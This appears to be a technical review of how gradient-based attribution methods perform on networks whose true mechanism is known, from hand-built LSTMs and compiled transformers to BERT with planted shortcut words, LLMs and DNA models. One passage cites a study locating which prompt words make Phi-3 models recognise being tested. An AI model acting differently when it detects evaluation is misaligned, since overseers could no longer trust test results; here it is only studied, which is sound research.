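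*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) extended the test to 14 methods and 21 datasets, using convolutional networks and transformers that were 100% accurate on held-out rows. Integrated gradients did best at ranking needed inputs, but it still scored at least one needed input below an irrelevant one in 26% of cases, compared with 32% for DeepLIFT and 45% for KernelSHAP. The 14 methods did not include the plain gradient, so the result does not show whether integrated gradients is better than saliency. The paper used different networks and a less demanding ground truth than the other experiments, but its result supports their finding that integrated gradients does comparatively well on Boolean formulae.

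All the methods did poorly on XOR. Schwenke and Atzmueller attribute this to giving each input a single score. In XOR, making x₁ true raises the output if x₂ is false and lowers it if x₂ is true, and a single score cannot represent both effects. They recommend scoring pairs of inputs, though an XOR of n inputs would need scores for groups of n.

They also argue that XOR is rare in practice, because one object in a photograph seldom rules out another. For example, a photograph of a dog may also contain a cat. This is plausible for object recognition, but the argument rests on examples and gives little reason to expect XOR to be rare in tabular data, where one field can reverse the meaning of another.

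## Hand-built recurrent networks that run known algorithms

A network trained on a formula can get every answer right by an unexpected method. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, removed this uncertainty by setting every weight by hand, so each network runs an algorithm chosen in advance. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) calls such models "glass boxes".

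Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) were a standard choice for text until transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, replaced them. Hao's results are therefore partly of historical interest, but readers can use the published weights to work out exactly where each gradient disappears.

An LSTM reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a memory, called the cell state, between steps. At each step it computes

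c = f × (previous c) + i × g

h = o × tanh(c)

where c is the cell state, g is the new content and h is the output of the step. The gates f, i and o are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much old memory stays, how much new content enters and how much of the memory shows in the output. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends, so both it and the gates can saturate.

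### The tasks and the methods

Hao used three tasks:

- **Counting:** does a string of a's and b's contain more a's than b's?
- **Pairs:** does a string of a's, b's, c's and d's contain an a before a b, a b before a c, a c before a d, or a d before a c? Other letters may come in between.
- **Brackets:** which closing bracket must come next? After "[([]" the answer is ")".

The counting network uses a counter, and the bracket network uses a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. Hao built two networks for pairs. One uses counters, and the other simulates a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads. All four networks solve their tasks perfectly.

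The network receives each letter as a list of zeros with a single 1. In the pair task, for example, a is (1, 0, 0, 0) and b is (0, 1, 0, 0). The baseline is all zeros, which does not represent any letter. Each method scores every number in the list, and Hao adds these scores to get one score per letter. Besides occlusion and the three gradient methods, Hao tested layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the units at each layer in proportion to their contributions.

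### Counting, and saliency's misleading zeros

The counting network has one memory unit. It adds 0.46 for each a, subtracts 0.46 for each b, and applies tanh to the total to get its score for "more a's". For aaabb, the weights give these scores:

| Method | Each a | Each b |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency, summed over the list | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient × input | 0.32 | −0.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.43 | −0.43 |
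| Occlusion | 0.43 | −0.30 |

An ideal method should give the two letters scores of equal size and opposite sign. Gradient × input and integrated gradients do this. Occlusion gives b a smaller score because removing b raises the total to a value where tanh is flatter.

Saliency gives 0 for every letter of every string because it adds the derivatives at each position, which are 0.32 for the "a" entry and −0.32 for the "b" entry. Keeping only the entry for the letter that is present would give 0.32 for an "a" and −0.32 for a "b", the same as gradient × input. The two match for any input made of zeros and ones, because multiplying by the input removes the derivatives for absent letters. So Hao ranks saliency last of the five methods partly because of how the scores were added up.

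The choice of which output to explain can also produce zero attributions. The network's score for "not more a's" is constant, so every method gives 0 when explaining it, even for a string of b's. Explaining the difference between the two scores would avoid this.

LRP instead assigns zero relevance to any opening stretch with equal numbers of a's and b's, because the counter is then at zero and there is no relevance to pass back. Hao loosened the gates so that the counter would not return exactly to zero. With the tightest gates, accuracy was 100%, but 99.8% of test strings had such a stretch. With the loosest, only 0.2% did, but accuracy fell to 90.1%.

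### Pairs with counters, and the effect of saturation

The counter network for pairs has seven counters. Four count the letters seen so far, and three count the b's, c's and d's that complete a pair. Each of these three has a gate that stays closed until a suitable partner has appeared. In acb, the b adds to a counter directly, while the a contributes only by opening the gate.

Occlusion, gradient × input and integrated gradients mostly give nonzero scores to the letters in a pair and zero to the rest. In aacb, occlusion and gradient × input give both a's zero because either a is enough to open the gate. Occlusion fails on OR because of the same redundancy.

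Saliency tends to score later letters higher, regardless of which letters they are. This happens because its sum includes the effect of letters that are not there, and a letter inserted later in the string has more possible partners before it.

Hao then varied a scale parameter u, which multiplies the inputs before they pass through tanh. The main experiments used u = 0.7, which gives gradient × input scores of 0.24 for a and 0.31 for b on the string accb. At u = 0.8 the gate is almost fully open, and the score for a falls to 0.004. At u = 8 the score for b has also fallen, to about 0.0000015, although the network still depends on both letters. Hao's heatmaps show anything below 0.00001 as zero.

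Integrated gradients still gives non-zero scores at u = 64. But Hao found that its heatmaps differ clearly between u = 8, 16 and 64, even though these networks add almost exactly the same amount to their counters for each letter. Hao notes that implementation invariance still holds in theory, because the three functions are not strictly equal, but concludes that the intuition behind it fails in practice.

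The weights suggest another explanation. Since u multiplies every input, the network with u = 64 gives the same output an eighth of the way along the path as the network with u = 8 does at the end. Raising u only makes the same sequence of outputs occur over a shorter part of the path, so the exact scores barely change. They are about 0.50 for a and 0.27 for b, and each varies by less than a millionth across the three networks.

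The finite sum does change. The gate opens about 8% of the way along the path at u = 8, but only 1% of the way along at u = 64. With 50 evenly spaced steps, the scores are:

| u | Score for a | Score for b | Completeness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.28 | +0.21 |
| 16 | 1.38 | 0.32 | +0.93 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.19 | −0.57 |

The steep sigmoid causes the same problem here. Hao's heatmaps probably differ because of the sum used to approximate the integral, rather than because of integrated gradients itself. The completeness gap, which is the difference between the total attribution and the change in the network's output from the baseline, would have revealed this.

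### The same answers from an automaton

The automaton network classifies every string as the counter network does but stores different information. Each memory unit stands for one combination of a state and the letter just read, and only one unit is active at a time. At every step, the network clears its memory, and its gates then select the next state.

Saliency, gradient × input and LRP assign relevance only to the last letter for the class the network chose. The last letter enters through an unsaturated tanh, while earlier letters act only through saturated gates, so their gradients are practically zero.

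Occlusion gives strange scores for another reason. Replacing a letter with zeros leaves no unit active, which the network treats as its starting state, so the automaton loses all information about the earlier letters. In aacb, zeroing the c means that only b is read from the starting state, which changes the answer and gives c a nonzero score even though it is irrelevant. In the counter network, the same replacement only skips the letter.

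Hao could find no pattern in the scores from integrated gradients. Along the integration path, every letter grows from zero to full strength. The gates respond to the previous state only when the letters are above about 62% of full strength. Below that, the network processes each letter as if it were the first. Most of the change in output comes when the gates switch, and the scores depend on the slopes of half-open gates, which the automaton never uses on a real string.

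These results are consistent with implementation invariance because the two pair networks, like the two versions of AND, agree on valid inputs but differ elsewhere. The pair networks differ on zeros and fractional letters.

### The stack, where every gradient is zero

The bracket network stores "(" as 1 and "[" as −1. For a stack with room for k brackets, it uses 2k + 1 memory units: k for the brackets, k for the height of the stack and one to mark the stack as empty. To find the new top of the stack, it adds the current symbol and the stored brackets, weighted by powers of two so that the most recent opening bracket always determines the sign. It then multiplies the sum by a large constant and applies tanh, which gives almost exactly 1 or −1.

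Saliency, gradient × input and integrated gradients all return zero for every bracket in Hao's examples. Saturation explains the zeros for the first two methods, but integrated gradients should handle saturation better.

For the one-symbol string "(", with a stack that holds four brackets and a multiplier of 50 (the value Hao used in the other networks), the score for ")" is tanh(tanh(800x)), where x is the strength of the bracket. As x goes from 0 to 1, the score rises from 0 to 0.76, almost entirely before x reaches 0.005. Exact integrated gradients would attribute 0.76 to the bracket. A 50-step approximation takes its first sample at x = 0.02, where the slope is already effectively 0, so the sum is effectively 0 too. The sum minus the change in score is therefore −0.76, whereas it would be 0 if the bracket really had no effect.

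LRP was the only method to identify the matching bracket reliably here. Occlusion found it in some strings and missed it in others.

### The deletion test

To compare the methods numerically, Hao took 100 random strings containing a pair and repeatedly deleted the highest-scoring letter, recomputing the scores each time, until no pair was left. The table gives the average share of the string deleted, where lower is better.

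| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| LRP | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Saliency | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |

On the counter network, integrated gradients is nearly optimal. It probably beats occlusion and gradient × input because it can assign relevance to redundant letters, which must be removed before the pair disappears. Saliency does no better than chance, but it would have matched gradient × input at 65.7% if Hao had scored only the letters present, so about 32 points of its deficit come from aggregation.

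On the automaton network, integrated gradients falls almost to chance, and only occlusion is clearly useful. A user who knows only that a network classifies every string correctly can't tell which column applies to it.

The earlier objection to deletion tests, that the altered input may be unfamiliar to the network, doesn't apply here, because deleting a letter leaves another valid string. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) measured how much unfamiliar inputs affect these tests on images. They hand-set the weights of an image classifier that detects exact colours and counts their pixels, then added units that disturb the count whenever an unfamiliar colour appears. Before they added those units, a deletion test's ranking of attribution methods agreed fairly well with the known answer, with a rank correlation of 0.61, but the units lowered it to 0.47. For the reverse test,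 which inserts pixels in order of importance, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.02.

On the same network, integrated gradients and occlusion passed Zhang and colleagues' accuracy threshold when the baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey, but failed when it was black. The two colours differ by only 20 brightness levels out of 255.

### Transformers with known circuits

Hand-building a transformer takes a lot of work, and *Tracr* (2023) automates it by compiling short programs into transformer weights. The resulting networks are unusual in that most of their weights are zero and, according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), they use only hard attention, which selects positions outright instead of blending them.

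In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made more realistic versions by training new transformers to follow the compiled ones. During training they copied internal values from one run into another and penalised the new network if its output didn't change as it should under the program. They also penalised any effect from components that the program doesn't use. The trained networks have ordinary-looking weights and a known circuit, meaning the set of components and connections that carries out the program.

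The tests on these transformers score internal connections instead of input letters. Activation patching replaces one internal value with its value from another run and measures how much the output changes. Attribution patching estimates that change from a single gradient, much as gradient × input does for inputs. A variant of attribution patching averages several gradients, as integrated gradients does.

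Plain attribution patching did poorly on 16 of these transformers. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect accuracy. The averaged version did much better. A randomly chosen result from it beats a randomly chosen result from the plain version about 89% of the time. The averaged version also showed no statistically significant difference from ACDC, a slower method that actually patches the connections. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the two are equally good, but 16 networks are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

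*MIB* (2025) trained one transformer with a known circuit to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". It measured each attribution method by the chance that a connection in the circuit scored higher than one outside it. Plain attribution patching reached 0.73. Averaging gradients while the input changes gradually gave 0.71, and averaging them while each layer's internal values change gave 0.81. The version Gupta and colleagues tested comes from the same work as this second variant. When the methods scored whole components instead of connections, averaging raised the result from 0.30 to 0.62.

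These results come from a single network and are noisy. Random scores should average 0.5, but the three random rankings in *MIB* averaged 0.44, so a difference of 0.02 means little. Exact activation patching scored even lower, at 0.28, so a good estimate of patching effects does not necessarily recover the circuit. *MIB* suggests that patching ran on too few examples, and that changing one connection at a time may not predict what happens when many change together.

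Two papers from 2026 still report the flat-gradient problem. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* found that, in a fully trained toy transformer, attribution patching's estimates were negatively correlated with the measured effects of patching, so the method tended to rank components backwards. The paper calls integrated gradients the standard fix. *Beyond Patching* says that a single gradient underestimates a connection's effect where the function is locally flat.

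Most networks have no known circuit, so researchers usually judge a proposed one by switching off everything else and checking whether the output stays the same. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this check on ten of the InterpBench transformers. They compared pairs of equally large circuits and counted how often the circuit that scored higher on the check reproduced fewer of the network's answers on new inputs. When they switched off connections by substituting values from other inputs, this happened in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the network. When they substituted zeros, the rate reached 70% on two networks. On one of these, which swaps neighbouring items in a list, the higher-scoring circuit reproduced on average 55 percentage points fewer of the answers.

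## Text classifiers, where inputs are words

A text model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's embedding in a table that covers its vocabulary. In the base version of BERT, a widely studied transformer from 2018, each embedding has 768 numbers.

The embedding lookup has no derivative with respect to the token, because there is no token halfway between row 500 of the table and row 501. The numbers in the embedding can vary continuously, so software differentiates the classifier's output with respect to them instead. A 768-dimensional embedding gives 768 partial derivatives per token, which the user has to reduce to one score before highlighting any words.

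### From many derivatives to one score

One common way to reduce a token's gradient to a single score is to take its L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) or its L1 norm (the sum of absolute values). The L2 norm is the fastest rate at which the output can change when the embedding moves a short distance in any direction. Another way is to take the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, which sums gradient × input over the token's entries and implicitly uses the zero vector as the reference point.

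The two reductions can rank the same words differently. Here are two words with embeddings of only two numbers each:

| Word | Embedding | Gradient | L2 length | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (1, −2) | 2.24 | 0 |
| B | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 1 |

If word A has the embedding (2, 1) and the gradient there is (1, −2), the output is very sensitive to A, but the dot product of the embedding and the gradient is 0. This is because shrinking the embedding towards zero moves it at a right angle to the gradient. Replacing A with a word at (1, 2) would change the output by about (1 − 2) × 1 + (2 − 1) × (−2) = −3. The dot product misses this because it considers only one replacement, the zero vector, which is not a word. The gradient's length is not zero here, but it can reflect directions in which no real word lies, and it doesn't show whether a word counted for or against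 the class.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, show the same conflict in a BERT model that classifies film reviews. In one review, gradient length gives the token "eastwood" the highest score of any token, gradient × input gives it the lowest, and integrated gradients gives it a middling one. A developer who suspected the model of judging films by the names in the review could not tell from these scores whether it did.

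Some researchers take the mean of the derivatives instead, which lets positive and negative entries cancel. In BERT they can cancel completely, because the model adds position information to each word's embedding and then applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the vector's mean and rescales the result to a standard size. Adding the same number to all 768 entries before this step therefore does not change the output. If software differentiates with respect to the embeddings before normalisation, the derivatives sum to zero, and their computed mean is only rounding error.

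### A path through points that are not words

Integrated gradients needs a baseline embedding for every token. The score of token i is the dot product of (xᵢ − bᵢ) with the average gradient along the path, where xᵢ is the token's embedding and bᵢ is its baseline. All the tokens move along the path together, so halfway along the path for "the movie was good", the network receives four vectors, each halfway between a word's embedding and its baseline. Probably none of these vectors is the embedding of any word.

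*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses integrated gradients to find which words make Phi-3 language models classify a prompt as a test rather than real use. It takes the difference between the model's scores for the two answers, averages the gradients of that difference over 50 steps, multiplies them by the original embeddings and adds up the products for each token. The standard method multiplies by the embedding's difference from the baseline, so multiplying by the embedding itself is correct only if the baseline is zero. Fifty steps may also be too few, since the attributions for several other language models settled only at around 500.

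The usual baselines are the zero vector, the padding token and the mask token. Each makes the attributions depend on how the model behaves on a different kind of unusual input.

The zero vector is not a token, and layer normalisation can make it a poor starting point. Normalisation undoes any rescaling, so a vector at 1% of its full strength gives the same output as the original. If the interpolation acts directly on the vectors entering this step, almost all of the change in output happens in a near-jump just above zero, where evenly spaced samples will miss it.

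Padding tokens extend short texts to a common length, and models normally ignore them. Enguehard (2023) warns in *Sequential Integrated Gradients* that the padding embedding could lie close to that of a real word because it is untrained.

BERT learned by predicting words hidden behind a mask token, so the mask is a more natural way to represent missing information. But BERT saw masks in only part of each sentence during that training, while a baseline made of masks replaces every word. Bastings and colleagues add that the mask does not appear during fine-tuning, the later training on a particular task. Models that write text from left to right, such as GPT-2, usually have no mask token.

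*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats an attribution as faithful only if the model was trained on the kinds of altered input used to define the scores.

### Discretized Integrated Gradients

One repair is to bend the path so that it passes close to real words. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, build such a path for each word as follows:

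1. List the word's nearest neighbours in the embedding table.
2. Choose one of them as an anchor.
3. Keep each entry of the anchor that lies between the word's entry and the baseline's. Replace every other entry with the word's own entry, moved 1/m of the way to the baseline, where m is the number of points.
4. Use the result as the next point on the path, then repeat from the anchor.

For example, suppose the word is at (4, 2), the baseline is at (0, 0) and m = 10. A neighbour at (3, 2.5) has a first entry between 0 and 4, so that entry stays. Its second entry is outside the range 0 to 2, so it becomes 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. The adjusted point (3, 1.8) is 0.7 from the neighbour. The Greedy version of the method picks the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment, and the MaxCount version picks the one with the most entries already in range.

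The score adds up the gradient at each point times the step to the next point. Sanyal and Ren require every entry to move steadily towards the baseline because they believe the sum would not otherwise approximate the integral. Enguehard shows that the requirement isn't necessary, which removes the reason for the third step.

The points are closer to words than those on the straight path, but they still aren't words. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the SST2 dataset of short film reviews, the average distance to the nearest word fell from 0.344 to 0.227. A sequence of points that are each near a word may also not correspond to a sensible sentence.

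The method also can't close the completeness gap simply by adding points, because the path then takes a longer route through more words and the gap grows. Sanyal and Ren instead insert midpoints between existing points. Doing this three times reduced the gap from 4.9% to 1.9%, but the method then did slightly worse on their main test.

Sanyal and Ren tested explanations by replacing the highest-scoring 20% of words with padding and measuring the fall in the log-probability of the predicted class. They also measured the fall in probability after deleting those words (comprehensiveness) and after keeping only those words (sufficiency). They report that their method beat the other gradient methods in eight of nine combinations of three models and three sets of film reviews. People also preferred its highlights to those of integrated gradients, though this measures how plausible an explanation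 looks, not whether it matches how the model worked.

An ablation weakens the case that the new method helps by staying near related words. On the longer IMDB reviews, the log-probability fell by 0.446 with integrated gradients and by 0.878 with the best version of the new method. When Sanyal and Ren chose anchors at random from the whole vocabulary, it still fell by 0.834, keeping about 90% of the improvement over integrated gradients. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) proposes another bent path and reports better results on almost all of the same measures.

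### Sequential Integrated Gradients

Enguehard was more concerned about moving all the words at once, because the interpolated sentence can mean something quite different from the original. Sequential Integrated Gradients moves one word at a time. To score a word, it replaces that word with the mask token, leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged and integrates along the straight line from the mask to the word. After scoring every word this way, it divides all the scores by their overall size, which doesn't change their order.

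By completeness, the scores of a word's embedding entries add up to

F(sentence) − F(sentence with word i masked)

This is the occlusion score with the mask token as the replacement. With 50 steps, approximating the score for every word in a 25-word sentence takes 1,250 gradient computations, while computing it exactly takes 25 extra runs of the model. Enguehard's comparison does not include occlusion, so it provides no evidence that the gradients add anything.

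Like occlusion, the method therefore handles redundant inputs poorly, so both uses of "great" in "a great, great film" can score zero. The scores also no longer add up to the difference between the model's output for the sentence and its output for a fully masked one. Enguehard says the method violates symmetry too, but the counterexample does not work. If a model treats two positions alike and both contain the same word, masking either one has the same effect, so their scores are equal.

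Enguehard repeated Sanyal and Ren's tests with both padding and mask baselines. The table gives comprehensiveness on SST2, where higher is better.

| Method | DistilBERT, padding | DistilBERT, mask | BERT, padding | BERT, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.235 | 0.345 |
| Discretized | 0.310 | 0.384 | 0.292 | 0.287 |
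| Sequential | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

With the mask baseline, ordinary integrated gradients outscores the discretized method on all three models and all three datasets, so the bent path's earlier advantage depended on a poor baseline. Sequential Integrated Gradients scores highest in most of these comparisons, and its scores barely depend on the baseline. However, the comprehensiveness test favours this method, because the test measures the effect of removing words and the method in effect does the same.

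The number of gradient computations grows with the length of the text. Scoring 2,000 IMDB reviews for BERT took about five days on one GPU. On SST2, using 10 steps instead of 50 reduced comprehensiveness only from 0.392 to 0.373. This was still higher than the 0.352 that ordinary integrated gradients reached with 250 steps.

### Planting a rule in the training data

Tests that remove words cannot show which words a model really used. Bastings and colleagues made this known by training classifiers on data that contained an artificial rule. They added invented marker words to the vocabulary and inserted them into copies of real texts, whose labels they then set according to one of three rules:

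- **One token:** marker 0 means label 0, and marker 1 means label 1.
- **Token in context:** the same markers determine the label, but only if a third invented word is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both markers are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The altered texts made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-word rules, Bastings and colleagues also put single invented words into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that one invented word alone would not reveal the label.

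To check that the models used the rules, the researchers tested them on texts that all contained the rule and had labels that followed it. Models trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7%. Models trained on the original data scored 50%, no better than chance, so the other words gave no useful information about these labels. This check is less certain than setting a network's weights by hand, but it works on ordinary trained models.

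The main measure is precision, the share of top-scoring words that belong to the rule, counting the top word for the first rule and the top two for the others. The table averages the published results over three datasets: SST2, IMDB and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. It includes LIME, which masks random sets of words and fits a linear model to the outputs. Integrated gradients uses 100 steps and explains the model's raw score.

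| Method | LSTM: one token | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: one token | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 length | 77% | 51% | 53% | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Gradient, mean | 37% | 33% | 36% | 41% | 42% | 42% |
| Gradient × input | 100% | 60% | 87% | 43% | 45% | 43% |
| Integrated gradients, zero | 100% | 78% | 86% | 43% | 45% | 43% |
| Integrated gradients, padding | 100% | 71% | 77% | 48% | 40% | 20% |
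| Integrated gradients, mask (unknown-word token for LSTM) | 100% | 76% | 76% | 80% | 57% | 60% |
| LIME | 100% | 78% | 77% | 99% | 75% | 75% |

Gradient length is almost perfect on BERT, but on the LSTM it typically finds only one of the two words in a rule. Gradient × input and integrated gradients do much better on the LSTM than on BERT. A user who tested the methods on only one architecture would choose the wrong method for the other architecture.

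How a word's gradient vector is reduced to a single score matters as much as the attribution method. Taking the vector's length and taking the mean of its entries both start from the same gradients, but their precision on BERT differs by more than 50 points. Bastings and colleagues blame the mean for another group's success rate of only 12–13% at finding a single planted word in SST2.

On BERT, integrated gradients from the zero vector has the same precision as gradient × input on every dataset and rule, whether with 100 steps or 1,000. Layer normalisation may be the reason, because it can keep the output constant along nearly the whole path. Using the mask baseline instead raises the average precision over the nine combinations from 44% to 65%, but explaining the predicted probability rather than the raw score lowers it to 43%. The probability saturates once the model is confident, so it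 changes over a shorter part of the path. Using 1,000 steps recovers some of the loss on the context rule.

Gradient length may do better partly because of how the test ranks words. Bastings and colleagues sort signed scores from most positive to most negative, so a rule word with a large negative score ranks at the bottom. On the LSTM with the context rule, a user would have to read an average of 212 words down the gradient × input ranking of an IMDB review to find both rule words, compared with 161 in a random order. Ranking by absolute value could narrow gradient length's lead, but the published results don't include that ranking.

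Bastings and colleagues suggest that gradients are less noisy in BERT because its residual connections carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, but they do not test this. Each result comes from a single trained model. The rule words had no pretrained embeddings, so a shortcut made of ordinary words might give different results.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. A classifier could beat chance only by using the articles, and theirs reached 97% accuracy. They then tested attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to the model's summary of the text. Articles received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. The paper tested gradient methods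 only on images.

In a second test, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. Zhou and colleagues ran it on models that first select a few words and then classify the review from those words alone. These models selected almost only articles, including some from the half where articles carried no information about the label. The classifier ignored those articles, so some of the words that appeared to explain the prediction had no effect on it.

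Zhou and colleagues also note that a model can use the absence of a word. If only positive reviews contained a marker, a classifier could identify negative reviews by the missing marker, and a method that highlighted nothing in them would not be wrong. The one-token rule in the other experiment largely avoids this problem, because its training data also include texts with no marker, and their labels depend on sentiment.

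### Large language models

*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) puts the known cue in the prompt instead of the training data. In one task, most examples turn two letters into four, which fits both "add two" and "double". A single example that turns three letters into five shows that the rule is "add two". An attribution method passes if this decisive example gets one of the two highest scores, which would happen 20% of the time by chance in a prompt with ten examples.

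The tests covered six tasks and six models from the Llama-2, Gemma-2 and Mistral families, which had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were fine-tuned on the tasks. Gradient length usually did better than gradient × input, and integrated gradients did worst of the three on every task. The gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models. On Gemma-2-2B, the zero baseline did better than the padding baseline on all six tasks.

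Ye and colleagues suggest that a partly formed prompt may no longer describe the same task, so gradients from the middle of the path may explain the answer to a different question. This is plausible, but their comparison also put integrated gradients at a disadvantage. They used the other methods to explain the difference between the right answer and the one the wrong rule would give, but used integrated gradients to explain only the probability of the right answer, which can also rise because of examples that support both rules.

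The model also does not always need the cue. When Ye and colleagues removed the decisive example from a task about letter positions, Gemma-2-2B still got 98% of the questions right if the correct rule was its default, and 0.5% if it was the other rule. The example made little difference to the first group of questions, which is probably why even occlusion ranked it in the top two only 58% of the time.

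The methods did worse when a 27-billion-parameter model reasoned in writing before answering. Gradient length ranked the decisive example in the top two 38% of the time, gradient × input 30%, integrated gradients 23% and occlusion 17%. Occlusion assigned 82% of its total score to the model's own reasoning, which already contained most of what the model needed to answer.

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu et al., 2026) reports a larger comparison on newer models, without a planted cue. It measures how far the log-probability of the correct next word falls when the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens are replaced with zeros or, in separate runs, with padding. The table gives the average fall on LAMBADA, a set of stories in which the last word depends on distant context. A larger fall is better.

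| Model | Gradient length, zeros | Integrated gradients, zeros | Gradient length, padding | Integrated gradients, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | 1.16 | 0.69 | 1.35 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.34 | 1.39 | 1.73 | 1.80 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 1.78 | 1.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Gradient length therefore keeps its lead on Llama but not on Qwen, and on Gemma the lead depends on how the test removes tokens. The smaller model in each family shows the same pattern. On a German-to-English translation task, integrated gradients scored best on Gemma-3 4B when zeros replaced the tokens, but this lead also disappeared with padding.

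Liu and colleagues ran integrated gradients with only 20 steps. They attribute its weaker results partly to the start of the path, where the inputs are unlike anything in the training data and a few tokens attract attention regardless of their content. In most settings, they got the best results by using gradient length to explain the model's confidence or its whole distribution of next words, instead of the score of a single word.

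Long texts and scattered evidence can also cause trouble. *TracLLM* (2025), which sums gradient lengths over whole passages to find the ones responsible for an answer, reports that noise in the gradients hurts the results. Ye and colleagues, however, found that gradient methods did as well or better as the number of examples in the prompt rose from 10 to 100. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which proposes a competing method, gradient × input and integrated gradients both did much worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when the sentiment of a review was spread over many words.

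## Models of DNA and molecules

DNA has only four letters, A, C, G and T, so a user can try every possible replacement for each letter, which is impractical for words. In chemistry, a program can check whether a molecule contains a given fragment, so researchers can label molecules by their own rule and know which atoms a correct model should use.

### The direction with no data

Many genomic models predict whether a transcription factor, a protein that helps switch genes on or off, will bind to a stretch of DNA. These proteins recognise short patterns of bases, called motifs, and biologists use attributions to find the motifs a model has learned.

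The model receives each base as four numbers in one-hot coding, the same form as the letters in Hao's networks, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and C is (0, 1, 0, 0). Every valid input lies on the simplex, the set where the four numbers are non-negative and add up to 1. The network also accepts numbers that add up to 0.5 or 2, but no training example constrains its output for them.

Suppose a network's output includes the term 0.8 × (a + c + g + t − 1), where a, c, g and t are the four numbers at one position. The term is zero for every real sequence, so it never affects a prediction. But it adds 0.8 to all four partial derivatives at that position.

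In *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023) remove the component of the gradient at right angles to the simplex by subtracting the mean gradient across the four bases at each position. The unit vector in that direction is n = (½, ½, ½, ½), so the component of the gradient G along it is (G·n)n. G·n is half the sum of the four derivatives, and multiplying by n halves it again, so every entry of (G·n)n is the mean of the four derivatives.

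For example, gradients of (0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.8) for A, C, G and T all look large. Their mean is 0.8, so the corrected gradients are (0.1, 0, −0.1, 0). Replacing A with G lowers the input for A by 1 and raises the input for G by 1, so the estimated change in output is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. The corrected gradients give the same estimate, because the mean cancels when one base replaces another. The correction therefore matters only to a user who reads each score on its own. If the base present is A, for instance, its gradient × input score falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

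Integrated gradients has the same problem with the usual all-zero baseline, because the four numbers add up to less than 1 everywhere on the path except at its end. The extra term above would raise the position's score by 0.8 and lower the output at the baseline by 0.8, so the completeness gap would not change. A baseline of ¼ for each base avoids this by keeping the path on the simplex. The differences from the baseline are then ¾ for the base that is present and −¼ for each of the other three. These sum to zero, so any amount shared by all four derivatives cancels. With constant gradients of (0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.8), the score for A is 0.1, the same as the corrected value.

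Neither remedy makes the gradient fully reliable. Real sequences lie only at the corners of the simplex, so a network can also behave oddly on mixtures of bases, as networks trained on Boolean formulae do on values between true and false.

### How much the correction helps

Majdandzic and colleagues tested the correction on 20,000 artificial sequences of 200 bases. Positive sequences contained three to five motifs from a small core set, while the motifs in negative sequences came from the core set and 100 others. The researchers trained each of four convolutional network designs 50 times and compared the attributions with the known motif positions. The correction consistently improved saliency, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad.

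They call the improvement substantial, but Majdandzic and Koo (2021) called it "small, but significant" in an earlier version of the work, *Statistical correction of input gradients for black box models*. The smaller claim fits the geometry better. At each position, the correction can raise the cosine similarity with the truth by at most 1 − cos(angle), where the angle is between the gradient and the simplex. This limit is 0.09 at 25 degrees, which was about the standard deviation of the angle at motif positions, and 0.5 at 60 degrees.

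Large angles were still common. In each map, the angle was above 60 degrees at about 5–15% of positions, above 45 degrees at 10–20%, and above 30 degrees at 20–40%. A random gradient direction in four dimensions would exceed those angles about 6%, 18% and 39% of the time. Over whole sequences, the shares are therefore close to chance, although Majdandzic and colleagues write that the learned function largely aligns with the simplex. Alignment was somewhat better at motif positions, where the standard deviation of the angles was below the roughly 33 degrees expected for random directions.

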